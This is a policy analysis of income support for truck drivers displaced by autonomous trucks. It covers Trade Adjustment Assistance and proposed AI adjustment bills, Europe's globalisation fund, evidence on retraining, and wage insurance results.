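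TAA could also cover workers at a certified firm's supplier if the certified firm had bought at least 20% of the supplier's output, or if losing its business had contributed importantly to their layoffs. Workers at firms that finished, packaged or transported a certified firm's goods could qualify in a similar way. Under the same rule, a truck stop's cooks and cashiers could qualify if the truck stop made at least a fifth of its sales to one carrier. Few truck stops depend that much on a single carrier, though, and the staff could qualify only after the carrier's drivers had. If the carrier shrank by not replacing drivers who left, no drivers would be certified, so the truck stop's staff couldn't qualify either.

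### The lapse and the proposed replacements

Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new workers on July 1, 2022, when its legal authority expired. Truck drivers would have struggled to qualify even before that. For the programme's last year, Congress limited new petitions to workers who produced goods, which excluded service workers such as drivers.

The shutdown also hurt people who thought they were already covered. The U.S. Department of Labor (2022) warned that workers laid off after June 30 would get nothing, even if their group had a certificate. Others kept applying, and 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting in December 2024, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024). Representative Linda Sánchez, who has sponsored a bill for a seven-year renewal of TAA, puts the number of workers at nearly 200,000.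 The U.S. Department of Labor closed its online filing system in May 2025 but still takes petitions by fax and email, though it can't rule on them.

Neither attempt to revive TAA has got far. Senators introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Reauthorization Act of 2025* in April 2025. Sánchez's bill has been with a House committee since March 2026, and all 29 of its sponsors are Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026). Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January. Even if renewed, TAA would not help a driver who lost work to an American company's trucks on American roads, because the programme covers only foreign competition.

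The closest proposal to an automation version is a plan to study one. The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in December 2025, would spend $1 million to design a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program". The study would cover how much proof workers should need, whether they should apply alone or in groups, and whether the government could give quick preliminary approvals. Representative Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House draft, includes a similar study. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* found six bills on the subject in the year to March 2026, mainly about collecting data and supporting training.

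Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, introduced in July, would not require workers to show that AI was the sole or primary reason they lost work. The Department of Labor would instead use statistics to decide which groups get priority for training and other services. One priority group is workers whose hours, earnings or job opportunities have "materially declined", which could include many drivers who are never laid off.

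The bill has two weaknesses for truck drivers. Its list of suggested statistics starts with unemployment claims and wage records, and owner-operators rarely appear in either. Its priority groups are also so broad that drivers would compete for the money with a large part of the workforce, including new graduates and people who want to move into growing industries. Congress would still have to approve the spending, and the airline programme failed at that step.

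### Three drivers who lose the same freight

Suppose three people haul freight between Dallas and Houston.

The first is an employee whose carrier buys 50 driverless trucks and lays off 80 drivers, including her. TAA's rules were written for this kind of worker. If an automation programme used the same rules, the purchase would be strong evidence that automation caused her layoff, and she would probably qualify once the Department certified her group. She can also claim unemployment insurance, because she lost her job through no fault of her own.

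The second is an owner-operator. Competing carriers buy driverless trucks, freight rates fall by 10%, and his income drops from $60,000 to $40,000, as in the earlier example. He still has work, so he can't cite a layoff in a petition, and because he is self-employed, there is no employer to investigate. Unemployment insurance generally excludes the self-employed. Many truckload carriers misclassify their drivers, so he might persuade a state agency that the carrier he hauls for is really his employer, but he would still not be unemployed.

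The third driver is an employee who earns 60 cents a mile. Her carrier moves its best loads to driverless trucks, and her weekly miles fall from 2,500 to 1,700, which cuts her weekly pay from $1,500 to $1,020. After two months she quits. TAA counted people as partly laid off if both their hours and their pay fell by at least 20%, so she might have qualified while she still had the job. But if she spent the lost driving time waiting unpaid at docks, her hours may hardly have changed. Quitting would have ended her claim, because TAA required a layoff for lack of work. Unemployment insurance pays people who quit only if they had good cause, and states differ on how large a pay cut must be to count. In most states, she could not have drawn partial benefits before quitting either, because she earned too much at $1,020 a week.

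| Driver | Automation programme with TAA's rules | Unemployment insurance | Payment to every adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee laid off after the carrier buys driverless trucks | Yes, if her group is certified | Yes | Yes |
| Owner-operator whose rates fall | No | No | Yes |
| Employee who quits after losing miles | No | Depends on the state | Yes |

The last column shows a universal basic income, which would pay the same amount to a driver who had lost nothing. Some cheaper designs would again exclude the owner-operator. A negative income tax, for example, tops up incomes below a set level. If that level were $30,000, he would get nothing, because he still earns $40,000 after losing a third of his income.

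Two bills would broaden unemployment insurance without going that far. Senator Bennet (2025) and colleagues proposed a Jobseeker Allowance for unemployed people outside the regular system, including the self-employed. An owner-operator would qualify only if he stopped driving. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026 would extend the regular system to more workers and pay benefits for up to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. The Economic Policy Institute, in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, also favours protecting people who lose a job "for any reason". A laid-off driver would then not have to argue about why he lost his job, but people who lose income without losing a job would still need other help.

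TAA did have a separate branch for one group of self-employed people, farmers, who could qualify if the national price of their crop fell more than 15% below its average for the previous three years and imports had contributed importantly. The government could use freight rates in the same way, without requiring a layoff. But the owner-operator in the example would miss a 15% cutoff, because his rates fell by only 10%. A 5% cutoff would include him, but freight rates fall by more than that in an ordinary slump, so investigators would again have to work out how much of the fall came from driverless trucks.

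### Why displacement in trucking is hard to see

Any programme that bases eligibility on layoffs will miss much of the harm in the truckload sector, where carriers can shrink by not replacing drivers who leave. Some of those drivers will have quit because they could see that there would be less work, but carriers will record their departures as ordinary turnover.

Contractors are even less visible. If a carrier offers them fewer loads until they give up, they file no unemployment claims and the carrier reports no layoffs.

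State agencies often learn about large layoffs through notices filed under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, and then send staff to help the workers. The law requires 60 days' notice, but only from employers with at least 100 full-time workers, and about nine in ten American carriers have ten trucks or fewer. Contractors don't count towards the 100. Neither do employees who have worked for the company for less than six months of the past year, and they can be a large share of the drivers at truckload carriers.

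Even a large carrier can avoid giving notice. The law generally applies when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs within 30 days. Those people must also make up at least a third of the site's workforce, unless the site is closing or at least 500 people lose their jobs. A driver's site is usually the terminal she is based at or takes her assignments from. A carrier with 30 terminals could therefore lay off 40 drivers at each, or 1,200 in total, without giving federal notice. A cut in hours counts as a job loss only if it is more than half and lasts six months, so the driver who went from 2,500 miles to 1,700 would not count either.

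The PREPARE Act would add information about AI to these notices. That could help investigators look into job losses at a less-than-truckload terminal, where turnover is low and a large cut in jobs would probably mean layoffs. But investigators would learn little about truckload drivers whose carriers never have to file a notice. Tax records of individual earnings would be more useful for those drivers, because they can show a fall in income for both employees and the self-employed.

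### The European fund

The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund began in 2006 as a response to trade, like TAA, but its rules now also cover job losses from automation. Self-employed people qualify too, as long as they had fewer than ten employees and have closed their businesses.

The fund normally needs at least 200 displaced people, down from 500 before 2021. They can come from one company and its suppliers within four months, or from many small firms in the same industry and region within six months. Governments can ask for exceptions in small labour markets. Counting small firms together makes sense for trucking, since most European hauliers are small too. If 25 hauliers in one Polish region each laid off eight drivers over six months, those drivers could qualify together. The American notice law would not require any of those 25 hauliers to give notice of the layoffs.

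The three drivers would still be treated differently in Europe. The laid-off employee would count towards the 200. The owner-operator would count only after giving up the business, and the driver who quit probably would not count, because the fund covers redundancies and contracts that employers don't renew. Drivers cannot apply themselves. A national government has to apply and pay part of the cost, and the money goes mainly on training, job-search help and start-up grants.

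The fund is also tiny. In 2024, EU governments cut its annual limit from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices. At €5,000 a person, that would help 6,000 people a year across all EU industries. In the International Transport Forum's fastest scenarios, 300,000 to 500,000 European truck drivers would lose their jobs each year at first. Those scenarios now look far too fast, but helping even a fiftieth of the lower number would use up the fund's annual limit.

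### Age and years in the industry

The International Transport Forum suggested basing support on a driver's age and time in the industry, with the most generous terms for long-serving drivers aged about 55 to 60. These drivers are several years from retirement, but retraining them may cost more than it brings in. The Forum also wanted to discourage people from becoming drivers just to collect the money.

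The railway agreements count years with one employer, but counting years in the industry would suit the truckload sector much better. Suppose a programme paid $2,000 for each year worked. The average truckload driver would get $5,600 for 2.8 years with the same carrier, but the average long-haul driver would get at least $32,000 for more than 16 years in the occupation. Applicants would need to prove that they had driven for a living. A commercial licence would not be enough, because millions of licence holders don't drive trucks. Employees could use tax records showing which carriers had paid them, and owner-operators could use tax returns and freight contracts.

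A strict age limit would be harder to defend, because many of the drivers most exposed to layoffs in the mid-2030s will still be under 55. If the best terms start at 55, a driver laid off at 54 with 25 years' experience could get much less than someone a year older with the same experience. Payments that rise gradually with age would avoid this.

Few people seem likely to become truck drivers just to qualify for help. A recruit would have to train, stick with a job that many people quit within months, and then be laid off. Congress could remove the incentive by counting only years worked before it announced the programme. That would save money but disadvantage new drivers, who are more likely to be immigrants or people of colour. The 1960 deal on the Pacific docks similarly left out the B men.

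A bigger problem is that drivers who planned to leave might wait to be laid off so they could collect the payment. In the earlier example of 60,000 job cuts in a year, 42,000 drivers leave on their own and carriers lay off 18,000. If a quarter of those 42,000 waited, layoffs would rise to 28,500. Paying drivers who leave voluntarily would remove the reason to wait, and it would also help those who quit because they were getting too few miles. But at $20,000 each, paying all 60,000 would cost $1.2 billion, compared with $570 million for the 28,500, and much of the extra money would go to people who would have left anyway.

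## Does retraining work for people like truck drivers?

Nearly every plan for displaced workers includes retraining, but the evidence that it works is mixed. The best programmes have raised earnings by more than a third, while others have left people no better off or slightly worse off. The good results come mainly from programmes that choose their trainees carefully and work closely with employers, which makes them very different from programmes open to any displaced driver.

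### What happened to people who retrained under TAA

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is a relevant example because many of its participants were mid-career workers whose old jobs were not coming back. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) followed participants in 26 states for four years after they lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. The researchers could not assign people at random because everyone eligible had a right to the programme, so they matched participants with similar manufacturing workers from the same areas who had claimed unemployment insurance at the same time but couldn't use TAA.

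Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, while the comparison group spent 6. About 51% of participants gained a qualification, compared with 21% of the others. Yet in the fourth year participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group and worked slightly fewer weeks.

Only 37% of people who took occupational courses were working in the field they had trained for. The share was over half for transport, production and skilled health care, but about a third for repair work, office work and health care support.

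The timing was bad for trainees, many of whom finished their courses during a deep recession, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work before it started. The result also depends on the comparison group. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, TAA appeared to raise employment by the end of the four years, but not earnings. They treat this as the most favourable estimate, because people who use up their benefits tend to be struggling to find work.

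Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, found much better results by using differences among the investigators who ruled on TAA petitions. Some approved more petitions than others, and which investigator a group got was largely a matter of luck, so workers who got a lenient one should otherwise have resembled those who got a strict one.

Suppose lenient investigators approve 80% of petitions and strict ones approve 60%. If the workers assigned to lenient investigators go on to earn $10,000 more on average over ten years, the extra 20% of approvals must account for the whole difference. The effect of an approval is then:

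$10,000 ÷ (0.80 − 0.60) = $50,000

Those inputs are invented, but $50,000 is roughly what Hyman found in census records covering about 300,000 workers. People who took up the benefits gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, and were still $50,000 ahead after ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher wages. The annual gain had shrunk to nothing by the tenth year. It faded only in states where training was short, so Hyman suspected that short courses taught skills that soon went out of date.

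The gain came at a high cost of about $50,000 a person, made up of two years of training at about $10,000 a year and income support at another $15,000 a year. Hyman estimates that the programme returned between 0% and 9.1% a year on the money spent and earnings lost. The true return may be higher, because some approved workers never used the programme and others might have claimed disability benefits without it.

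Hyman's design is stronger because matching can't rule out that people who chose a year of training had worse job prospects to begin with. Hyman also followed workers for ten years, long enough for a slow payoff to show up. But the $50,000 applies to workers whose petitions a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject, and people with clearer cases may have gained more or less. The estimate also combines the effects of training and income support. Hyman argues that training produced the lasting gains, but acknowledges that separating their effects needs more work.

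A 2011 study by Reynolds and Palatucci compared TAA participants who trained with those who didn't. It found that training raised the chance of finding work by 10 to 12 percentage points and cut earnings losses by 8 to 10 points, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). The people who chose to train may have been more determined or in better health, so the courses may not explain all of the difference.

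### Choosing trainees and involving employers

Starting in 2011, the Department of Labor randomly assigned more than 30,000 people in 28 local areas to three levels of help from its main programmes for low-income adults and displaced workers. One group could use only basic services such as job listings, a second could also get one-to-one help from staff, and a third could get all of that plus money for training. Thirty months later, people with access to staff help were earning more than those without it, but adding the offer of training money made no detectable difference.

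That result is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the courses were useless. Many people who weren't offered the money found training elsewhere, so the trial compared groups whose training rates differed only somewhat. Thirty months is also a short time for someone who spends the first year or more in a classroom. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that older American trials also found no statistically significant gains in employment or earnings.

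Sector programmes have done much better. These train people for a particular industry, such as health care or computer support, after asking local employers what skills they need. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes, including Year Up, Project QUEST and WorkAdvance. Earnings rose by between just over 10% and more than a third, and the gains lasted. They came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than from more people finding work.

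But the programmes turned many applicants away. Only about one in five WorkAdvance applicants passed its screening for basic skills and motivation. The trial randomly assigned those who passed to the programme or a control group, so the gains are real for people like them. It did not test how the programme would have worked for the applicants who were screened out. The programmes also served low-wage workers, many of them young, who had more room to raise their pay than a 50-year-old driver earning $57,000.

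TAA took anyone in a certified group who met its conditions, and trainees mostly picked a course and hoped to find work afterwards. The sector programmes started with jobs that employers wanted to fill and chose people who could do them. Programmes also differ in how long the training lasts. Federal training vouchers outside TAA cost about $500 million a year for around 200,000 people, or $2,500 each, which usually buys a short course. In Hyman's study, the gains from this kind of course faded.

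A truckload driver in his twenties with a few months' experience is quite similar to the people in the sector trials. The TAA results are a better guide for a less-than-truckload driver in her late forties, who is much more like a TAA participant.

### The Retrainability Index

Jacobs and Canedy studied the programmes that a displaced driver would use today. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) funds most federal help with job search and training. They analysed more than 23 million records of people who used it between 2017 and 2023, and gave each person a score on what they call the Retrainability Index:

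index = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine mental tasks − 0.25 × change in routine manual tasks

The score runs from −1 to 1, and anything above zero counts as a better outcome. Routine tasks count against a job because they have been the easiest to automate. A move to a lower-paid job can therefore count as a success if the new job is less routine. For example, if a driver's pay score falls by 0.1 but the routine manual score of the new job is 0.3 lower, the result is −0.05 + 0.075, or 0.025.

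Only about 5% of participants received any formal training. That figure is low partly because most of the records belong to people who only got help looking for a job. The paper's figures imply that about 18% of participants in the funding stream for displaced workers were trained. Afterwards, 45% of all participants with usable records returned to their old industry and 27% to the same occupation.

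Training seems to have made little difference on average. About 61% of trained participants had a better outcome, compared with 58% of untrained participants. When Jacobs and Canedy matched trained participants with similar untrained ones, the trained group scored very slightly lower. Registered apprentices scored 0.038 points higher than similar people, but the match was imperfect. Apprentices were younger than other participants and more likely to have a job when they started.

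| Group | Share with a better outcome |
|---|---|
| Registered apprenticeship | 71% |
| Training designed for a particular employer | 71% |
| Paid training on the job | 61% |
| Occupational skills courses | 59% |
| No training | 58% |
| Low-income adults' funding stream | 66% |
| Displaced workers' funding stream | 49% |
| Aged 20–24 | 65% |
| Aged 40–44 | 56% |
| Aged 50–54 | 53% |
| Aged 60–64 | 47% |

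People in the displaced workers' stream did worse than low-income adults, probably because they had more pay to recover. Trainees had typically been earning about half as much as other participants, often after a bad spell, so many would have earned more the next year even without training. A driver who has just lost a steady job starts from much higher pay.

A person's old occupation predicted the outcome better than anything else in the data, including age, education and the local unemployment rate. Average scores by occupation ranged from zero to 0.67, with half at 0.06 or below. Jacobs and Canedy don't give a separate result for former truck drivers. People from low-paid, routine jobs had the most room to improve, so drivers' pay would probably improve less than cashiers' pay, for example.

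All these shares are probably too high. Jacobs and Canedy could score only people who had wages after leaving the programme, which leaves out anyone who stayed unemployed. Only 7.6% of trained participants and 0.7% of the others had complete enough job records for the main version of the index. They reweighted the data to make up for this, but reweighting can't recover the outcomes of people who never found work.

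The paper also describes the effect of training on routine work as a small improvement, but by its own formula, trained people moved into jobs with slightly more routine manual work. Their index scores rose because their pay did. Truck driving may help explain the increase in routine work, since it was the most common occupation after training. It accounted for 16% of trainees with a recorded job, about three times as many as registered nursing.

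### What could drivers retrain for?

Truck drivers' test scores suggest that many would find classroom training hard. According to the International Transport Forum, drivers in the United States and Europe scored below other workers in literacy, numeracy and especially problem solving with computers. They also scored below people in similar jobs, such as taxi and train drivers. About 70% of American drivers and 60% of European ones have completed high school, so a course that requires a diploma would exclude a large minority.

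The tests mostly measure office skills. They don't show whether someone can concentrate for ten hours, stay calm when a tyre blows out or sort out a problem alone at night. The Forum counts these abilities among drivers' strengths and suggests they would be useful in jobs monitoring automated systems. It is less optimistic about jobs with a lot of customer contact, because long-haul drivers get little practice at it.

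Jobs supporting driverless trucks would make the most use of what drivers already know. Torc's *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) lists new jobs for hub operators, remote assistants, technicians and inspectors, but Torc develops driverless trucks and has an interest in the answer. *Autonomous Trucking Combined with Appropriate Policy Could Increase Job Quality, Road Safety* (D'Agostino, 2026), a brief from the University of California, Davis, similarly concludes that people will keep lasting roles in trucking, though policy will affect whether the jobs are good ones. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts from industry, labour and government.

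In *Autonomous Trucking*, the longer report from the same project, D'Agostino and Fuller (2026) expect people to keep working in the cab, in trip preparation and in remote support. They also expect systems that assist a driver to spread faster than trucks with empty cabs, which would give drivers more time to adjust. Interviews are a good way to find out what kinds of work will remain, but they can't establish how many people will do it.

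Official statistics don't count remote truck assistants separately, but a rough calculation can estimate how many would be needed. Transport Topics' *How Self-Driving Trucks Could Create New Jobs* explains that each assistant would watch a group of trucks, and the group could grow as companies expand. Suppose 1,000 trucks each cover 200,000 miles a year at 60 miles an hour, and one assistant watches ten moving trucks at a time. The trucks would need about 333,000 hours of assistants' time a year, or about 167 full-time jobs. If each assistant watches 30 trucks, the number falls to about 56. On the earlier estimate, the same trucks would replace about 1,800 drivers.

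Inspections could provide more work. If someone spends an hour checking each truck before every 450-mile trip, the same fleet would need about 220 inspectors. Adding the higher estimate for remote assistants brings the total to fewer than 400 jobs. Local driving would employ many more people than these new jobs, and long-haul drivers already have the licence for it.

Repair work is a better prospect, because driverless trucks will still wear out brakes, tyres and engines. Diesel mechanics earned a median of about $60,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, slightly more than heavy-truck drivers. But a driver who switches at 45 would start on a trainee's pay, and only about a third of the TAA participants who trained for installation, maintenance and repair jobs ended up in them. An apprenticeship with a carrier or truck dealer would carry less risk than a college course,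 because the driver would have a job while training.

Cannon reports a more encouraging figure from Steer's study for Aurora, that 82% of people who work on autonomous vehicles earn more than the national median wage. Many of the roles don't require a degree. However, today's workforce includes the engineers who develop the technology, so the figure is a poor guide to what a former driver would earn at a transfer hub.

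The new jobs may also be far from where drivers live. Inspectors and mechanics have to work where the trucks stop, for now mostly in Texas and neighbouring states. Remote assistants could work anywhere with a reliable connection, but a company is likely to put them together in one or two offices. A driver in rural Mississippi might live hundreds of miles from either kind of job.

Outside trucking, health care employers hire many people who retrain, but pay and training vary widely by job. Registered nurses earn more than $90,000 a year but usually study for at least two years first. Nursing assistants can train in a few weeks but typically earn less than $40,000. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40% of federal trainees go into low-paid support jobs of this kind. For most long-haul drivers, such a job would mean a large and lasting pay cut.

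### Will the new jobs last?

AI could also take over the job a driver retrains for. A 2017 International Transport Forum review included one forecast that put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation and another that put the figure at 9% because it allowed for differences between people with the same job title. The higher forecast rated occupations in computer science, law and finance as safe. Language models can now do much of the work in those fields, so office jobs no longer look clearly safe.

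The Forum also cited the economist David Autor, who expected skilled trades, medical support, food service, cleaning and security work to survive. That list has proved more accurate. Plumbers, electricians and mechanics work with their hands in places that differ from one job to the next, which is still difficult for robots. But the trades may get crowded if office workers who lose their jobs retrain for them at the same time as truck drivers.

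The Retrainability Index doesn't show which jobs are safe from AI. Over the past few decades, how routine a job was gave a reasonable guide to its risk of automation, but a person could move from a routine warehouse job to a less routine office job, score well on the index and be more exposed to AI than before. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge this and cite related research by Hyman and others, which found that WIOA participants who aimed for AI-intensive jobs paid a wage penalty.

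Given so much uncertainty, training in skills that several employers would pay for is safer than a course built around one developer's system. A technician who can repair truck electronics could also work on buses or farm machinery. A remote assistant trained only on one company's software would have a harder time finding other work if that company failed or needed fewer assistants.

### Who would gain from more retraining?

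If Congress copied the sector programmes, the money would go mainly to drivers who could pass the entry tests, attend classes and persuade an employer to hire them. These drivers would tend to be younger and better at reading and maths than the average driver, and many would have found decent work without the training. Dropping the screening would be fairer but would probably produce worse results. A compromise is to give weaker applicants a preparatory course in maths or computing and let them reapply.

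Many drivers also couldn't afford to train. The average worker in Hyman's study gave up only about $10,000 to do so, partly because many would otherwise have been out of work. A truck driver with a clean licence may give up more. If she could start a local driving job at $45,000 but takes a one-year course with $15,000 in income support instead, she gives up $30,000. If her new job then pays $5,000 a year more than the local one, she will need six years to recover that money.

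Now that TAA is closed to new workers, federal training money usually comes without extra income support. In most states, regular unemployment benefits last 26 weeks or less, while the average TAA participant spent 49 weeks in training. Retraining is therefore easiest for people with savings or a working spouse. Apprenticeships pay people while they learn, but they made up only about 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24.

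Suppose a 58-year-old driver trains for two years and gives up $10,000. His yearly gain in earnings is largest in the third year, then shrinks steadily until it disappears after the tenth, so his net gain over ten years would be Hyman's $50,000. He comes out about $40,000 ahead if he retires at 65, but only $15,000 ahead if he retires at 62, which is less than a third of what the programme spent on him.

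Retiring at 65 costs him little in this example because most of the gain comes early. A bigger concern is that a driver of 58 may not get the average gain. In the study by Schochet and colleagues, the youngest participants had caught up with their comparison group by the middle of the third year, but older participants still earned less at the end of the fourth. Employers may be reluctant to hire a 60-year-old beginner, even one with a certificate. Short courses and help finding a local driving job would suit most drivers of that age better than two years of college.

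Driverless trucks could also make retraining less useful for people who have never driven a truck. Truck driving has been a popular way out of low-paid work because the training is short and the pay is good for someone without a degree. About 1% of WIOA trainees worked in truck transportation before training, and about 6% did afterwards. Trainees had a median age of 30, and more than 60% had low incomes. If carriers stop hiring long-haul drivers, many people like them will have to train for work that takes longer to learn or pays less.

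## Can wage insurance or income support replace lost pay?

Drivers who retrain give up income now in the hope of higher pay later. Under wage insurance, they instead take a lower-paid job as soon as possible, and the government makes up part of the difference in pay for a limited time. Unemployment insurance doesn't cover this drop in pay. Riddell (2013), writing about Canada, thought wage insurance promising because most of the loss from displacement comes after people are back at work.

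### The American scheme

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered wage insurance to displaced workers aged 50 or over from 2002 until it closed to new applicants in 2022. It paid half the gap between old and new wages for up to two years. Congress repeatedly changed the other rules. The table lists them, based on the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Side-by-Side Comparison of TAA Program Benefits* and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Matrices of Programs* (2021).

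| Rules in force | Most a worker could get | Limit on new yearly pay | Deadline for finding a job | Training as well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2002 | $10,000 | $50,000 | 26 weeks | No |
| From 2009 | $12,000 | $55,000 | None within the two-year claim period | Yes |
| From 2011, and again from 2015 | $10,000 | $50,000 | None within the two-year claim period | Yes |
| 2014–15 and 2021–22 | $10,000 | $50,000 | 26 weeks | No |

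Under the more generous versions of wage insurance, the two-year payment period began when the worker found a job or ran out of ordinary unemployment benefits, whichever came first (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*). A driver whose unemployment benefits ran out after six months and who found work after a year would therefore have had about 18 months of payments left.

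Suppose a 55-year-old driver earned $60,000 and now earns $42,000. The gap is $18,000, and he gets half of that, $9,000, in the first year. He gets only $1,000 more before reaching the $10,000 cap early in the second year. Over the two years he loses $36,000 in pay and recovers 28% of it.

Wage insurance that replaces half of lost pay for two years pays one year's loss in total, so the cap reduces benefits for anyone who loses more than $10,000 a year. The limit on what a new job can pay hurts well-paid drivers even more.

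| Old pay | New pay | Pay lost over two years | Wage insurance | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $44,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | 50% |
| $60,000 | $42,000 | $36,000 | $10,000 | 28% |
| $90,000 | $49,000 | $82,000 | $10,000 | 12% |
| $90,000 | $52,000 | $76,000 | $0 | 0% |

The driver who takes the $49,000 job receives $108,000 over two years, while the one who takes the $52,000 job receives $104,000. This difference could give people a reason to accept a lower wage, but Hyman and colleagues found no cluster of workers earning just under the limit.

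Inflation explains much of the problem. The cap and the limit were the same in 2022 as in 2002. To keep pace with prices, they would now have to be roughly $18,000 and $90,000. At those levels, the driver whose pay fell from $60,000 to $42,000 would recover half his loss, and the one whose pay fell from $90,000 to $52,000 would get $18,000 instead of nothing.

Another rule suits factory workers better than truckers. The new job had to be with a different employer, so a driver whose carrier moved her from the highway to a lower-paid local route would get no payment, while one who lost his job and took the same kind of route with another employer could.

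The scheme also compared hourly wages and left out overtime. Suppose the $60,000 driver worked 70 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, or about $17 an hour. If his new $42,000 job takes 45 hours a week, he earns almost $19 an hour, so his wage has gone up and he gets nothing. An agency that treated his mileage pay as the wage for a 40-hour week would instead find that his wage had fallen and compensate him. Comparing yearly earnings would be simpler, but it would also compensate drivers for working fewer hours, which some of them will want to do.

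### What the offer did for workers over 50

Hyman and colleagues measured the effect of wage insurance by comparing workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. The two groups should be much alike, except that only the older one could get wage insurance. The study covered 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms that had applied for TAA. The younger workers at approved firms could still get training and extended unemployment benefits, so the study compares wage insurance with the rest of TAA rather than with no help.

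Disability benefits complicate the comparison, because they also become easier to get at 50 and draw some people out of work. To allow for this, the researchers looked at workers whose TAA applications the government had rejected. These workers faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance. Two years after the job loss, employment jumped by 8.8 percentage points at age 50 in the approved group and dropped by 7.7 points in the rejected group. The estimated effect of wage insurance is the difference:

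8.8 − (−7.7) = 16.5 percentage points

Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect disappeared by the end of the fourth year, as people without wage insurance found jobs too. By then, eligible workers had earned $18,260 (27%) more than they otherwise would have, not counting the insurance payments.

Most of the gain came from getting back to work sooner. Eligible workers spent about 16 fewer weeks out of work over the four years. People in the study typically earned $8,000 to $10,000 a quarter once re-employed, so those weeks are worth around $11,000. That is close to the two-thirds of the gain that the researchers attribute to extra time in work. The rest came mainly from higher pay in the fourth year, which is harder to explain.

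Nearly half of the 16.5 points comes from the correction for disability benefits, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the rejected workers are a fair comparison. One check suggests they are. Disability rules loosen again at 55, when wage insurance rules don't change, and employment among the approved workers fell about as much at that age as it had among the rejected workers at 50. The main results also come from firms where the researchers expected many people to claim. The estimated gains ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000, depending on how strictly they chose the firms.

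The scheme appears to have more than paid for itself. The average recipient got $5,600, but many eligible workers never claimed, so the cost was about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration. The government gained $10,818 per eligible worker by spending less on unemployment benefits and collecting more tax, about $7,700 more than the scheme cost.

A scheme for truck drivers might save the government less. Under TAA, people in training could draw unemployment benefits and income support for up to 130 weeks, so getting someone into work early could save a lot. Doing the same for a driver with only 26 weeks of benefits would save less. But slightly under half of the savings, around $5,000, came from extra tax, and that alone would cover the cost.

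The workers in the approved group had been with their employer for about seven years on average and earned about $45,000, in 2010 prices. Their length of service was closer to that of less-than-truckload drivers than truckload drivers. If a driver gained as much as they did, the extra earnings and average payment would total about $21,000, roughly a quarter of the $80,000 loss that Groshen and colleagues estimated for a typical displaced worker. Most of the $21,000 would come from the driver's own wages. The researchers found no sign that the effect varied with education, race, sex or local unemployment, but they could measure it only for people close to 50.

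### Why a similar offer failed in Canada

In the 1990s Canada tested a version that was more generous in most ways. The Earnings Supplement Project offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities 75% of their lost earnings, up to 250 Canadian dollars a week, for as long as two years. Only about two in ten received a payment. The offer made little difference to how people looked for work or whether they found it.

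Random assignment usually gives better evidence than comparing workers on either side of an age cutoff. However, the Canadian sample was small, and workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks to receive the supplement, so it didn't help those who couldn't find one. SRDC's *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* reports that in focus groups partway through that period, people were eager to work and saw the supplement as "an attractive cushion", but most had decided that jobs were hard to find.

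Hyman and colleagues think the 26-week deadline for finding a job explains much of the difference between the Canadian and American results. More than 40% of the eligible American workers who found jobs took longer than that. The American pilot of 2002 had the same deadline and attracted few people. A German scheme that required workers to apply before starting their new job also attracted few. Nobody has tested the same scheme with and without a deadline, so other causes are possible, such as the state of the Canadian job market. The TAA rules in force when the programme closed had restored the 26-week deadline. If Congress copied those rules for truckers, the result could look more like Canada's.

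### Does wage insurance subsidise bad jobs?

Wage insurance makes a low offer more attractive. Ignoring the cap, a job is worth this much to an eligible worker each year:

new pay + ½ × (old pay − new pay)

While the payments last, the driver who used to earn $60,000 receives a total of $51,000 if he takes a $42,000 job and $45,000 if he takes a $30,000 job. Critics worry that he will settle for the $30,000 job and be stuck in it when the payments end.

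That doesn't seem to have happened under TAA. Eligible workers earned slightly more in their first full quarter back at work than ineligible ones, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 11%. A second test used the age, size and industry of the firms people joined to predict what those firms paid, and ruled out a fall in predicted pay of more than about 3%. Eligible workers didn't change employers more often or get smaller raises either. This is probably because employers make worse offers to people who have been out of work longer, so someone who is willing to take less but searches harder and finds work three months earlier can end up with the same pay.

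A more serious concern is that employers could capture some of the money by offering lower wages. They had little chance to do so under TAA, because fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible and the state paid workers directly without telling the employer. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns that employers might lower their wage offers under a larger scheme.

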